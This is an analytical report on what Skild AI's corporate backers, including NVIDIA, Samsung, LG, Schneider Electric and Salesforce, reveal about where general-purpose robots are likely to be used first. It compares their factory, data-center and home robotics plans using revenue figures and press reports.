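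### What NVIDIA sells to robot developers

NVIDIA offers developers a product for each stage of making a robot. Developers train the robot's model on NVIDIA's data center computers, run it through practice tasks in NVIDIA's simulation software, and then put a small NVIDIA computer inside the robot.

The simulation software, Isaac Sim, loads a file describing the robot's parts and joints, along with the objects it has to handle. It then calculates how everything moves and collides, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. With a companion program, Isaac Lab, a developer can run thousands of copies of the simulation at once on a single GPU and vary the weight, friction and lighting in each, so that the model doesn't learn behavior that only works in one virtual setting. Skild's pre-training depends heavily on this kind of simulated training.

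NVIDIA lets developers use Isaac Sim and its humanoid model GR00T for free to increase its hardware sales. GR00T could compete with Skild's product, even though NVIDIA has invested in Skild.

Selling computers that go inside robots is a newer business for NVIDIA. It launched one, Jetson Thor, in August 2025 at $2,999 per module for customers buying a thousand. A robot needs a computer on board because it would react too slowly to catch a slipping object if it had to send every camera image to a distant data center and wait for an answer.

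For now the training side is worth far more to NVIDIA. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, the company had revenue of about $216 billion, including about $194 billion from data centers and about $2.3 billion from cars and robots together. If ABB's customers fitted a Jetson Thor module to all 430,000 of their robots at the launch price, NVIDIA would take in about $1.3 billion, or 0.6% of that year's revenue.

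Skild has to buy or rent computing power for training long before any customer relies on its robots, and it needs about the same amount whether the robots work in warehouses or hospitals.

### Automating the assembly of NVIDIA's servers

NVIDIA does have an interest in one particular place robots could be used, the factories that assemble its servers. NVIDIA designs the servers, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron build them. In April 2025 NVIDIA announced that it and its partners planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States within four years, including at new plants in Houston and Dallas. It said it would use its own software to simulate the plants and build robots for them. Skild's work on an assembly line in Houston fits that plan.

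Much of server assembly is done by hand. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell cabinets holds 72 GPUs connected by more than 5,000 copper cables. Cables are difficult for robots to handle because they bend differently each time, so Yaskawa's trial with flexible objects is relevant here. Other jobs, such as pressing a circuit board into its slot or driving screws, vary less but still need precise control of force.

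NVIDIA also releases a new product generation about once a year. A conventional robot line can take months to design and program, so it may run only briefly before the product changes. Software that adapts from a few examples would be worth more here than in a plant that makes the same part for ten years.

NVIDIA can reduce the work of assembling servers by changing their design. In January 2026 it announced that the trays in its Vera Rubin generation have no internal cables and that workers can assemble them up to 18 times faster than Blackwell trays. That leaves less labor for a robot to save. The remaining jobs should be easier for a robot, but they may also be easy enough for a cheaper, conventional machine.

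### NVIDIA's other robotics investments

NVIDIA and its venture arm have backed a wide range of robot companies. The table gives a selection.

| Company | What it develops | Where its products work |
|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | Humanoid robots | Factories, later homes |
| Field AI | Software for many kinds of robot | Construction and industrial sites |
| Dyna Robotics | Robot arms and a general model to run them | Restaurants, laundries |
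| Bright Machines | Automated assembly cells | Electronics plants, including server assembly |
| Machina Labs | Robots that shape sheet metal | Aerospace and defense plants |
| Carbon Robotics | Machines that kill weeds with lasers | Farms |
| Moon Surgical | A robotic assistant for surgeons | Operating rooms |
| Serve Robotics | Delivery robots | City sidewalks |

These investments cover so many settings that NVIDIA's stake in Skild should barely change a forecast of robot use in any one of them.

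NVIDIA has also invested in at least one of Skild's competitors. Dyna, which trains a general model for handling objects, raised $120 million in September 2025 from investors including NVIDIA's venture arm, Samsung Next, LG Technology Ventures and Salesforce Ventures. All four corporate groups also invested in Skild. Another competitor, Field AI, sells software for robots of different shapes, as Skild does.

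Some signs suggest that NVIDIA has a closer interest in Skild. It invested in 2025 and again in January 2026, whereas it sold its shares in Serve Robotics in late 2024. The Houston line also gives Skild a role in making NVIDIA's own products. However, Bright Machines is a more direct bet on server assembly, so NVIDIA's investment in it would better support the argument that electronics plants will be among the first places to use robots.

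### Does NVIDIA fund its own customers?

Critics of NVIDIA's investments argue that the company is funding its own sales. NVIDIA buys shares in a startup, the startup spends the money on NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA reports the purchase as revenue. They say this makes demand look stronger than it would if every customer had to raise the money elsewhere.

The arrangement can be a bargain for the supplier. If Skild spent all of NVIDIA's reported $25 million on NVIDIA's hardware, NVIDIA would get the money back as revenue and still own the shares. At a gross margin of roughly 70%, the hardware would cost about $7.5 million to produce, so that would be the effective cost of the stake before other expenses and tax.

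Critics often cite Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that by 2000 had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing. When many of those customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and the future sales. The critics' main modern example is OpenAI. In September 2025, NVIDIA said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed NVIDIA's systems.

NVIDIA replied in a note to analysts that November. It had put about $4.7 billion into such investments in the first nine months of its fiscal year, roughly 3% of its revenue. It argued that the companies it backs raise most of their money from others and earn most of their revenue from outside customers. NVIDIA buys shares rather than making loans, so a failed startup would not leave it with unpaid debts as Lucent's customers did. Its argument that these investments were small weakened in February 2026, when it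 committed $30 billion to OpenAI, about 14% of its revenue for the year just ended.

The argument about size still holds for Skild. NVIDIA probably didn't invest in the company to increase its own sales, since it takes in $25 million about every hour. If Skild spent its entire $1.4 billion Series C on NVIDIA's products, the purchases would equal less than 0.7% of NVIDIA's annual revenue.

The critics' point is more useful as a warning against treating NVIDIA's stake as evidence of demand from factories. Most of the Series C came from other investors, and some of their money will probably go to NVIDIA for computing. NVIDIA therefore gains when a well-funded company trains large robot models, whether or not that company ever sells many robots.

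SoftBank could create a similar problem. If it completes the ABB purchase and ABB then pays for Skild's software, part of Skild's revenue will come from a company its lead investor owns. Those sales would be real, but they would be weaker evidence of demand than sales to a manufacturer with no shares in Skild. It would be better evidence if ABB's own customers kept paying for the software after trying it.

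### The first uses that each business favors

SoftBank's robotics investments are mainly in factories and warehouses. It agreed to pay $5.375 billion for a maker of factory robots and had already spent about $3.2 billion on warehouse automation. Pepper, its best-known attempt at a robot for shops and homes, has ended.

Skild's opportunity in warehouses is fairly limited. AutoStore's robots already bring bins to a picking station, where a person often still has to find the right item and lift it out. A model that can grasp unfamiliar objects would suit that step. But Skild would have to do better than Berkshire Grey, which SoftBank owns outright and which has been selling picking robots for years.

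Skild has more opportunity in factories, because ABB has customers in many industries but no general-purpose model of comparable scope. Loading machines and picking parts from bins are more likely first uses than welding or painting, which conventional programs already handle well. Because of the Chinese ban, SoftBank is more likely to try Skild's model in Europe and North America.

NVIDIA has business reasons to favor electronics assembly, specifically of its own servers, as an early use for robots. It can influence how its manufacturers build the servers and redesign the parts to suit a robot, and a faster line would let it sell more in a market where buyers often wait for delivery. The case for this rests on the plans for American plants and the work in Houston, and NVIDIA's stake in Skild adds little to it. Foxconn and the other manufacturers run the lines and employ the workers, so they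 will have to be convinced that the robots are worth paying for.

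## Samsung and LG: electronics factories and household machines

Samsung and LG run many of their own assembly lines, so they can try a robot without first persuading a contract manufacturer. They also sell washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners to millions of households. Their stakes in Skild could therefore support robots for factories or homes. Both companies discussed their robot plans during 2026 and intend to start in their own factories.

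### Samsung's factories

In March 2026 Samsung Electronics said it would turn its plants into AI-driven factories by 2030 and bring humanoid robots into production, according to AsiaOne's *Samsung Electronics gears up for debut of its first humanoid robot* (2026). It plans to build the robots in Gumi, the South Korean city with its smartphone factories. In July it set up a unit called Robotics eXperience (RX), which reports to co-chief executive TM Roh and handles research, strategy and sales. On 26 November the unit showed its first humanoid prototype to Samsung's board.

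Samsung designed the prototype for precise production-line work, such as rotating an object and adjusting its grip (Kim, 2026, *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*). The Korea Herald (2026), in *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus*, reported that Samsung is developing two models, a compact one for complex tasks and a human-sized one that can exert more force. Samsung may show both in January 2027 at CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas.

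The attention to hands comes from phone assembly, which requires picking up tiny components, turning them the right way round and fitting them into tight spaces. Conventional automation does this badly. The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026) reported that each of the robot's hands has 20 motors and joints adapted from the hinges of Samsung's folding phones. The robot can also swap its two battery packs by itself to work for 24 hours, which is more useful in a plant running three shifts than in a household.

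Reliability is the hard part. Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics lab at RX, said in September that a factory owner would laugh at a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, because the line needs 99.99%. A robot that repeats a step every 30 seconds, day and night, does it 2,880 times a day, so it would fail about 29 times a day at 99% and about twice a week at 99.99%.

Samsung has not published how many humanoids it wants or which line will get them first. Its chip plants are poor candidates, since overhead carriers already move the wafers without people. Phone assembly has more manual work left, and Gumi is a sensible place to try robots on it. But Samsung makes most of its phones in Vietnam and India, where labor is cheaper, so even a successful trial in Gumi might spread slowly.

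In July 2026 Samsung announced 60 trillion won of investment in Yeongnam, the southeastern region that includes Gumi. According to Digi.no's *Samsung satser på roboter i egen enhet*, about 19 trillion won (roughly $12.5 billion), a little under a third of the total, is for physical AI infrastructure and humanoid robot factories. Some of that will pay for computing, and the rest for factories making robots that Samsung could both use itself and sell to others.

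### Rainbow Robotics, and the absence of a Skild project

Samsung's main robotics holding is Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean company started by the researchers who built Hubo, the country's best-known early humanoid. Samsung first bought shares in 2023. At the end of 2024 it announced that it would raise its holding to about 35%, making it the largest shareholder and Rainbow a subsidiary. Samsung paid around 350 billion won in total for the shares, more than twenty times what it reportedly invested in Skild in 2025. Rainbow's founder, Oh Joon-ho, now leads Samsung's Future Robotics group.

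Rainbow makes robot arms, four-legged robots and two-armed robots on wheels, and Samsung said when it took control that it would use such machines in manufacturing and logistics. Skild's software could in principle run on Rainbow's hardware, but Samsung seems to be developing its own software. Kim says RX trains the humanoid by having it imitate human movements and then practice repeatedly in virtual environments, which closely resembles Skild's method.

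Neither Samsung nor Skild has announced a joint project, though Samsung has obvious places for one. Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, has about ten robot pilots at Samsung affiliates and plans to launch a platform in 2027 that divides work among robots and connects them to factory equipment (박, 2026, *로봇에 일감 나누고 설비 연결···삼성SDS·LG CNS, '통합 운영' 경쟁*). Samsung has been a shareholder for a year and a half, and its public conduct still fits the motive Bloomberg's sources gave in 2025, which was to keep an eye on Skild cheaply.

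### Samsung's robots for the home

Samsung already sells robot vacuum cleaners to households. Their software is written for that one job, so they have little need for a general-purpose model.

Samsung first showed its more ambitious home robot, Ballie, in 2020. Ballie is a rolling ball with a projector and cameras. In April 2025 Samsung said it would go on sale that summer, but did not launch it then. Ballie has no arms, so it could not have done housework.

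Hauser described robots that do chores and help older people as a longer-term ambition. Kim likewise reported that Samsung's strategy is to put humanoids to work at its own manufacturing sites first, then expand to homes and service businesses. Samsung's target for its factories is 2030, and it has given no date for homes.

Samsung has also invested in household robots through Samsung Next, one of the group's venture arms, which took a small stake in 1X in its early 2024 funding round. 1X develops a humanoid for the home. Samsung's own engineering effort, however, has gone into factory work.

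### Which part of LG invested in Skild

LG is a group of separately listed companies, and what the Skild stake implies about where LG expects to use robots first depends on which company wanted it. LG Electronics makes appliances in its own plants and develops home robots. LG CNS is a systems integrator, so it mostly installs systems at other companies' sites. LG Technology Ventures invests for the group.

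The 2025 purchase involved two of them: LG CNS supplied the money and LG Technology Ventures made the investment.

The January 2026 purchase is less clear, because Skild's announcements say only "LG". Arise TV named LG Electronics. However, its article called Samsung and LG new backers when both had invested the year before, and it placed Skild's $4.5 billion valuation in mid-2024, a year too early. LG Electronics is among the companies behind the venture fund, so it may have an indirect interest in Skild whoever signed the January papers. (For Samsung there is less to untangle, as both Arise TV and SiliconANGLE named Samsung Electronics.)

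The available evidence suggests that LG's interest in Skild began at the integrator, so Skild's technology seems more likely to be used first in the integrator's clients' buildings than in LG's own appliances.

### What LG CNS and Skild agreed to do

LG CNS was the first South Korean company to form a strategic partnership with Skild, according to AMCHAM Korea's *Members' News*. The Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS Moves to Lead 'Physical AI' Era* listed patrols and care for older people among the city services that LG CNS planned to sell with Skild's model. The agreement specified types of work but no customer, site, number of robots or start date.

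DigitalToday reported that LG CNS has since run multiple trials of robots trained on data from logistics, retail distribution and manufacturing sites. It described the Skild partnership as a way to develop models for particular industries, but did not link any specific trial to Skild's model.

Lee Jun-ho, who runs LG CNS's logistics and city business, told investors on 30 October 2026 that the company was winning more full orders after robot trials in manufacturing and logistics (김, 2026, *LG CNS "로봇 실증, 실제 수주로…구독형 사업 확대"*). It was also discussing patrol, reception and safety work with customers inside and outside the group. LG CNS wants to sell its robot platform, PhysicalWorks, by subscription.

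The company has a pressing reason to find customers outside LG. Third-quarter revenue in the division that includes robots fell 3.9% from a year earlier, to 294.5 billion won, as LG's other companies ordered less. The company has been finding customers in defense, pharmaceuticals, electronics and batteries, and expects its smart-factory business outside the group to double in 2026.

The most specific site is Tower Palace, a luxury residential complex in Seoul, where LG CNS agreed in August to deploy four-legged security robots, according to Nam (2026), in *LG CNS to deploy security robots at Seoul's Tower Palace*. The robots would patrol common areas and underground parking lots, look for falls and fires, and let managers talk to people through them. LG CNS planned about two months of tests before starting regular patrols in the fourth quarter. The work resembles the security and inspection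 work that Skild lists among its own settings, but LG CNS credited PhysicalWorks and did not mention Skild.

As of early December 2026, neither company had publicly identified an LG CNS client that had moved from piloting Skild's software to deploying it. This could have happened without an announcement, since integrators often don't name their suppliers. But LG CNS now has several other sources of robot software, so its orders don't necessarily involve Skild's.

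### LG Electronics takes its home robot to a factory

LG Electronics introduced CLOiD, a home robot, in January 2026. It has two arms, five-fingered hands and wheels, and it folded laundry at CES. LG intends the robot to share the housework with LG's appliances. For example, a connected refrigerator can open its own door, which is difficult for the robot to pull open.

LG Electronics planned to put its CLOiD robot to work first on the washing-machine line at its Tennessee plant before the end of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*. After collecting data and improving the robot there, the company would take it to other plants, homes and commercial spaces. The Next Web's *LG’s humanoid robot arrives in 2027, running Nvidia’s Isaac GR00T* (2026) reports that CLOiD was the only robot LG planned to put to work in 2026.

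Jeon Hye-jeong, a researcher at LG Electronics, gave a longer sequence at a seminar in South Korea's National Assembly in September. 권 (2026), in *LG전자 "로봇, 다음 먹거리로 고민"…'원 LG'로 클로이드 키운다*, reported it as follows:

1. LG's own factories, starting with jobs that are hard on people, such as painting
2. other companies' factories
3. packing and sorting in logistics
4. commercial spaces
5. homes

Jeon called the home a much harder environment because a child or a pet may suddenly run past. Even folding a towel is difficult, since the cloth changes shape depending on where and how hard the robot holds it. LG also found at CES that repeatedly folding towels heated the robot's joints, a problem for any machine that has to work a full shift.

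By late November, the factory plan appeared to be running close to its deadline. On 25 November, the head of LG Electronics' production engineering institute said the company was still preparing a factory test in which CLOiD would pick up bags and similar items (권, 2026, *LG전자, 세탁기 공정에 피지컬 AI 적용…"종착점은 자율공장*). If CLOiD reaches Tennessee in December, it will be for a pilot.

LG's robots for factory and laboratory work are further along. Engineers at the institute used a robot foundation model to hang the top panels of washing machines on the moving hooks of a paint line. The robot learned the movement from teleoperation. LG has also mounted an arm and sensors on a wheeled robot that finds and collects bags of factory waste. Other robots carry parts, handle laboratory work and patrol for hazards. The institute prefers to build each robot from the parts its job needs instead of copying the human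 body.

According to figures LG has published, automating a combined job, such as loading parts and clearing away the empty boxes, used to cost several hundred million won and now costs 60 to 70 million (about $40,000 to $46,000). To pay for itself within three years, a 300 million won installation must save a plant 100 million won a year, while a 65 million won installation must save only about 22 million. Many small jobs that were never worth automating would save enough to justify the lower cost. LG also wants to get a robot doing a new task within a week, down from the months such projects used to take.

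Skild also promises that robots can change tasks quickly and cheaply. However, LG did not say whose foundation model is used to hang the panels, and it has chosen a rival to Skild's model for its most prominent robot. That two-legged humanoid, which LG plans to unveil in early 2027, will run on NVIDIA's GR00T model and Jetson Thor computer, according to *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year* (Nam, 2026). LG Electronics is also developing its own models with the group's AI research institute.

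### Stakes in Skild's competitors

Samsung and LG have spread their money across robot makers and software companies. The table shows their better-documented holdings besides Skild.

| Investor | Company | What it develops |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | Rainbow Robotics | Robot arms, wheeled robots and humanoids |
| Samsung | Physical Intelligence | General-purpose robot software |
| Samsung Next | Dyna Robotics | Robot arms and a general model to run them |
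| Samsung Next | 1X | Humanoids for the home |
| LG CNS | Config | Technology for robot foundation models |
| LG CNS, through LG Technology Ventures | Dexmate | Two-armed robots on wheels |
| LG Technology Ventures | Figure AI | Humanoids and the model that runs them |
| LG Technology Ventures | Dyna Robotics | Robot arms and a general model to run them |
| LG Electronics | Bear Robotics | Serving and delivery robots |

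The Investor reported that the Skild and Config investments were both meant to strengthen LG CNS's robot foundation models. The Dexmate investment went through the same fund as Skild's, The Korea Times reported, and gave LG CNS a robot that can carry 15 kilograms in each arm and work for more than 20 hours on a charge. Figure (2025) listed LG Technology Ventures among the investors in a round of over $1 billion. *Samsung considers a stake in US robotics firm Boston Dynamics* (Farooqui, 2026) relayed Korean reports that Samsung had studied an investment in the company, which makes the Atlas humanoid.

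Partnerships that involve no shares can matter more than investments. In June 2026 LG CNS signed a long-term agreement with Genesis AI, which develops both a robot and its control model. Edaily reported that they would first test Genesis's robots in manufacturing and logistics at LG's facilities in the United States, then offer them to LG CNS's American clients. An LG plant in the United States would have suited Skild well as a first site, since Skild is an American company that LG CNS had backed a year earlier. LG specified a region, two kinds of work and a sequence for the Genesis rollout, but its public plans for Skild remained general.

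South Korea's government is also funding alternatives. Wang (2026), in *South Korea taps LG to localize robot simulation tech*, described a two-year, 34-billion-won project to develop domestic robot foundation models and reduce reliance on foreign simulation software. LG's role in the project gives the group another reason to keep some of this technology in-house.

A company that backs most of the serious contenders would probably have invested in Skild whether or not it meant to use Skild's software, so the stake is only weak evidence of such a plan. Suppose LG were certain to fill its plants with general-purpose robots and would choose one software supplier from five equally likely candidates, including Skild. Skild would still have only a 20% chance of getting the work.

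LG's bets are a better guide to the kind of place where robots will be used first than to which supplier will win. If LG tests Genesis's robots in a factory, uses another model to hang washing-machine panels and puts CLOiD on an assembly line, each project makes factory use more likely, whichever supplier wins. These projects aren't independent judgments, since one group chose them all, but they involve sites and engineers as well as shares.

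### Factories compared with homes

Neither company publishes separate budgets for factory robots and home robots, so the comparison has to use what they have disclosed.

| | Factories | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung: money | Part of about 19 trillion won for AI infrastructure and humanoid production | No separate figure |
| Samsung: dates | AI-driven plants by 2030 | "Longer-term", no date |
| LG: money | A 189.7 billion won contract for robot training, at first mostly for factory jobs | The same contract will help train CLOiD |
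| LG: dates | CLOiD in Tennessee by the end of 2026 | Last of five stages, no date |
| Number of robots | Not published by either company | Not published by either company |

LG Electronics will pay LG CNS 189.7 billion won (about $125 million) between August 2026 and July 2029 for processors, storage and other infrastructure at a "data factory" in Seoul, according to *SI 넘어선 LG CNS, LG전자 로봇 두뇌 키운다…'원 LG' 핵심축 부상* (장, 2026). That is about nineteen times what LG CNS invested in Skild in 2025. People at the data factory will operate robots to record manufacturing and sorting tasks, so that the robots can practice before they enter a plant. Jeon said that ten hours of usable data can take twenty hours to collect.

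The equipment will also serve CLOiD, and much of what a robot learns about gripping a part should carry over to gripping a cup. Some of the factory spending is therefore an early investment in home robots. This makes the totals a poor measure of each company's long-term interest in homes, but it doesn't change the order in which they plan to use the robots.

Robots could plausibly reach homes sooner than these plans suggest. Hauser's 99.99% figure applies to a production line, where one failure can stop everyone downstream. A home robot that folds 20 towels a day and drops one every five days succeeds 99% of the time, and most owners would tolerate that. Samsung and LG also already have shops, repair staff and connected appliances, which Skild's other backers lack. LG is still expected to present CLOiD as a home robot at CES.

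But a robot can fail in worse ways than dropping a towel. A plant can fence off a robot, train the people around it and send an engineer when it gets stuck, while a family with a toddler can't do any of that. A factory can also spread the cost of a robot over several shifts. Samsung and LG both run factories and make household machines, and both put factories first and homes later, though they watch each other closely and may not have decided this independently.

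Judging by their own spending, Samsung and LG will use robots in factories first, probably several years before homes. LG's factory work focuses on fetching parts, hanging panels and removing waste, jobs at the edges of the line where a pause of a few seconds does little harm. Samsung is aiming for phone assembly, which is finer work and will probably take longer. Skild's best way into either group is through LG CNS and its outside clients, because LG Electronics and Samsung are both developing robots that don't need Skild.

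## Schneider Electric and Salesforce: factory controls, data centers and business software

Schneider Electric, like Samsung and LG, has factories where it could use robots, and it also has industrial customers who might buy them. Salesforce sells software for managing customers, staff and service visits, and has no factories.

### Schneider's businesses

Schneider Electric (2026) reported revenue of €40.2 billion for 2025. Both of its divisions employ field technicians who install and maintain equipment at customers' sites.

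| Business | 2025 revenue | Share of total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Management | €33.1 billion | 82.5% | Switchgear, backup power and cooling, for data centers and other buildings |
| Industrial Automation | €7.0 billion | 17.5% | Machine controllers, motor drives, industrial software and some robots |
| Field services (included in the rows above) | about €4.4 billion | 11% | Installation, maintenance and repair |

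Schneider's controls business is the closest to robotics. A modern production line usually has a programmable controller, a small rugged computer that signals each machine to start and stops everything if someone opens a safety gate. A robot running Skild's software would have to follow commands from such a controller. Schneider sells Modicon controllers and Lexium robots. RCR Wireless' *Schneider drives AI at US factory edge, EU industrial core* describes a new Modicon motion controller and an expanded Lexium line, from robots with a single axis of movement to more complex ones. Skild's model could in principle run on Lexium robots, though neither company has announced that it will.

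Schneider has been adding AI to its factory controls without Skild. In November 2026, Schneider Electric (2026) announced a system that connects its control software to Amazon's cloud services and keeps time-critical processing inside the plant. A month earlier, it agreed to work with NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE on "physical AI", though not mainly on robots. The agreement covers process and heavy industries, which run continuously. *Schneider, NVIDIA, HPE Ink AL Collaboration Pact* (gHale, 2026) contrasts their needs with the usual focus on humanoids and autonomous machines.

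Schneider Electric's Energy Management division is almost five times as large as its controls business and is growing faster because of data centers. *Half Year 2026 Results* shows that the division brought in 83% of the company's revenue in the first six months. Data-center demand at least doubled in the second quarter from a year earlier. Data centers and networks accounted for about a quarter of Schneider's orders in 2024. If Schneider's investment reflects its most pressing business need, that need is probably to make and maintain more electrical equipment, not to sell more robot controllers.

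### Jobs in Schneider's own plants

An electrical cabinet contains circuit breakers, wiring and busbars, the metal bars that carry heavy currents. Workers assemble many cabinets to order, so layouts vary, and a conventional robot would need new programming for each one.

Skild AI has described a similar job at Foxconn, in which two robot arms place a busbar and a spacer, drive 16 screws and remove the spacer. Many of the same movements would be useful in a switchgear plant. But a server line repeats one design thousands of times, while a cabinet line might handle several designs in a day, so success at Foxconn would not prove that the robots could do the work Schneider needs.

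Schneider's factory in Wuhan, China, could reasonably use robots that change tasks easily, because it makes so many products. Its product range grew by 239% between 2024 and 2026, and its automation rose by 55%, according to Manufacturing Digital (2026). At one point, nearly half the technicians were leaving, but Schneider solved this staffing problem without adaptable robots. It used AI to track gaps in skills, recruited through vocational schools and paid people more for learning new skills, which cut turnover to 6%.

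The table separates what the companies have documented from what their businesses merely suggest.

| Possible job | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting busbars, breakers and screws | Schneider's factories | Inference; Skild has documented a similar job at Foxconn |
| Routing and connecting wires in cabinets | Schneider's factories | Inference |
| Picking small electrical products for orders | Schneider's distribution centers | Inference |
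| Inspecting switchgear and cooling equipment | Customers' data centers | Inference for Schneider; Skild says it has robots in data centers |
| Connecting humanoids to a plant's other systems | Customers' factories | Schneider promotes its software for this, but has named no Skild project |

The last row comes from a newsroom article in which Schneider Electric wrote that its EcoStruxure platform lets businesses bring humanoid robots into daily operations. The claim is advertising for a software platform and doesn't commit Schneider to buying or selling any particular robot.

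Distribution centers are a plausible place to start because 47% of Schneider's revenue comes from individual products rather than complete systems. Many of these products are small boxed items, such as switches and breakers, and picking them is easier than connecting loose cables. But Skild would have to compete with established makers of picking robots, as it would in other warehouses.

Schneider has the money and reasons to change its production lines. In March 2025, Schneider Electric (2025) announced plans to invest more than $700 million in the United States, partly to meet demand for manufacturing and automation. It also gained €535 million from industrial productivity in the first half of 2026, which it credited partly to past spending on capacity, along with better technology and cheaper supplies. Designing a new line around robots is easier than adapting an old one, but Schneider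 hasn't said how much of either figure involves robots.

### Data centers as a place for robots

Skild listed data centers among the places where it was already working in January 2026, so this use doesn't depend on Schneider. Data centers suit robots because their floors are flat, their equipment stands in long identical rows, and few people walk through them. A power failure can be extremely expensive, which gives operators a reason to pay for frequent inspections.

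Much of the equipment an inspector would look at is the kind Schneider sells. *Schneider Electric unveils power solutions for AI data centers* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a backup power unit that supplies up to 1.25 megawatts per frame, and 38,000-volt switchgear that doesn't use SF₆, a powerful greenhouse gas. Switchgear is the set of breakers and switches that controls the power supply and cuts it off after a fault. A loose connection inside it heats up, often long before it fails, so technicians use thermal cameras to check for hot spots.

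*Connecting Robots with Enterprise Intelligence*, a post by the software vendor Newo.ai, lists thermal checks, gauge reading and leak detection among the jobs for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Robots could do all of these in a data center. Switchgear is harder to inspect than a pump or a pipe because a thermal camera can't see through a steel door. The operator has to fit a special window or have someone open the cabinet and risk an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge. A robot could open the door instead, keeping people away from the danger, but it would have to work handles and latches reliably next to live equipment.

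The main alternative to an inspection robot is a fixed sensor. A temperature sensor on a busbar can take a reading every few seconds, while a robot might pass twice a day. Schneider already sells monitoring and maintenance based on the condition of equipment, and it can install the sensors before a cabinet leaves the factory. In a new data center, Schneider's own products would therefore compete with a Skild-controlled inspection robot. Robots have better prospects in older buildings with few sensors, or where one robot can check hundreds of things, including leaks, blocked exits and doors left open.

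Whether a robot saves money also depends on how often a site needs inspecting. As an invented example, if each inspection round takes a technician two hours at $60 an hour, one round a day costs about $44,000 a year. A robot and software costing $60,000 a year would lose money at one round a day but save about $28,000 a year at two. A robot is therefore easiest to justify at a large site that needs frequent checks, provided technicians don't have to rescue it.

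Repair would be worth more than inspection, but it will probably come later. Replacing a failed part or reconnecting a cooling hose means touching equipment that can cost millions of dollars, so data-center operators have good reason to limit robots to inspection for a year or two before letting them remove anything.

Demand for data centers may also create work for robots in the factories that build their equipment. In September 2026, Schneider Electric introduced prefabricated power modules of 2 to 2.5 megawatts, with standard designs meant to cut deployment to as little as six months. Prefabrication moves electrical work from a building site to a factory and makes it more repetitive, and both changes make the work easier for robots. Schneider might use robots to build data center equipment well before its customers use them to maintain it.

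Schneider's other partnerships also favor this market. BriefGlance's *Schneider Electric Pushes Energy Intelligence at VivaTech 2026, Highlights AI Infrastructure*, a summary of company news, mentions agreements with SoftBank on AI infrastructure in France and with Foxconn on integrated data-center systems. Both companies have ties to Skild, so Schneider could work with Skild on a project that SoftBank or Foxconn arranges. The summary doesn't connect either agreement with robots.

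### Who bought Schneider's stake, and why

It is unclear whether Schneider's parent company or its venture fund bought the shares. Skild AI named "Schneider Electric" in its blog post but "Salesforce Ventures" for the other company, which might suggest that Schneider invested directly. That is weak evidence, since Skild also wrote simply "LG" when LG's earlier stake had gone through a fund. Schneider's usual vehicle would be SE Ventures, which AVEVA's *SE Ventures* describes as a fund of more than €1 billion backed by Schneider. (AVEVA is Schneider's industrial software company.)

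Neither Schneider nor SE Ventures has publicly explained the investment. In its January press release, Skild AI quoted only investors from SoftBank and IQT. As of early December 2026, no pilot, order or joint product involving Schneider and Skild was public. When Skild AI (2026) announced expanded industrial partnerships in March, the robot makers it named were ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots.

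*Combining Equity and Operational Synergies to Accelerate Product–Market Fit and Growth* (Viasnoff, 2026), SE Ventures' account of how it usually helps startups, lists Schneider's possible roles as sales channel, technology partner, customer and marketplace operator. Two of the fund's own examples show how differently these relationships can develop.

Poka makes software that gives factory workers instructions and training. SE Ventures invested $2.5 million in March 2020, and AVEVA agreed to resell Poka's software worldwide the next month. AVEVA eventually brought in about 20% of Poka's recurring revenue. In 2023 the software company IFS bought Poka, and SE Ventures earned a 5.7x return on its investment.

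SmartD, which makes electronic drives for motors, took much longer. SE Ventures first invested in November 2018. Schneider signed a research agreement with SmartD 21 months later, and a commercial agreement followed only in 2024 or 2025.

Schneider's investment in Skild was less than eleven months old in early December 2026. If Schneider had planned a quick resale agreement like Poka's, it would probably have announced one by now, but a technical partnership like SmartD's could still follow. The fund chose to present these two successes, so they are weak evidence of how often its investments lead to agreements. Poka also shows that an investment can produce both a sales partnership and a good financial return, and Schneider may well have wanted both from Skild.

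### Why a software company would invest

Salesforce's venture arm invests in far more companies than Salesforce could use as suppliers. According to Salesforce Ventures' *2025 Year in Review*, it has put over $6 billion into more than 700 companies since 2009, including the AI company Anthropic from 2023. It made 44 new investments in the year covered by the review. It also introduces startups to large businesses, and counted 815 commercial and partner introductions.

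The fund's AI investments roughly indicate how much it might have put into Skild. Salesforce reported that its $1 billion AI fund had invested over $850 million in 35 companies, or about $24 million each on average. A stake of that size would be less than 0.2% of Skild at the January valuation. The actual amount could be quite different, especially as the AI fund had invested all its money by the end of 2025 and the Skild investment may have come from elsewhere.

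In an August 2025 guide explaining why it invests in robotics, Salesforce Ventures (2025) argued that AI coding tools make software products easier to copy, while robots remain hard to copy because they have to work in the physical world. A software company would naturally find this argument attractive, since the same tools threaten its own business. The argument is also about profits, and would apply equally to robots in hotels, warehouses or mines.

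Salesforce Ventures praised Skild in its guide five months before the round, citing the company's work on "high-impact tasks across services and industrial sectors" and its combination of movement and object handling. But it also praised two competitors, Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, and expected several winners in each part of the market. Salesforce Ventures was evidently interested in Skild's technology before it invested, but its praise wasn't a forecast that Skild would win or that one industry would use robots first.

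Zhao and Hao, two of the fund's investors, were fairly wary of robot demonstrations. In *Risk and reward in the robotics space after a $7 billion leap* (2025), they advised investors to ask whether a person was secretly controlling the robot, and to interrupt its work if they could. They also warned about companies that get stuck in pilots or have to build a separate system for each customer. If they applied these standards to Skild, they presumably saw more than its videos, but they have not published what they saw.

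### Passing a service order to a robot

Salesforce has a more specific interest in robots because it sells software for dispatching technicians. Its Field Service product tracks each worker's location, skills and free time. Agentforce, its system of AI agents, can handle some conversations and scheduling. CX Today's *Salesforce Drops Another Version of Agentforce, This Time Targeting Field Service* describes an agent that identifies the job a customer needs, creates a work order and schedules an appointment.

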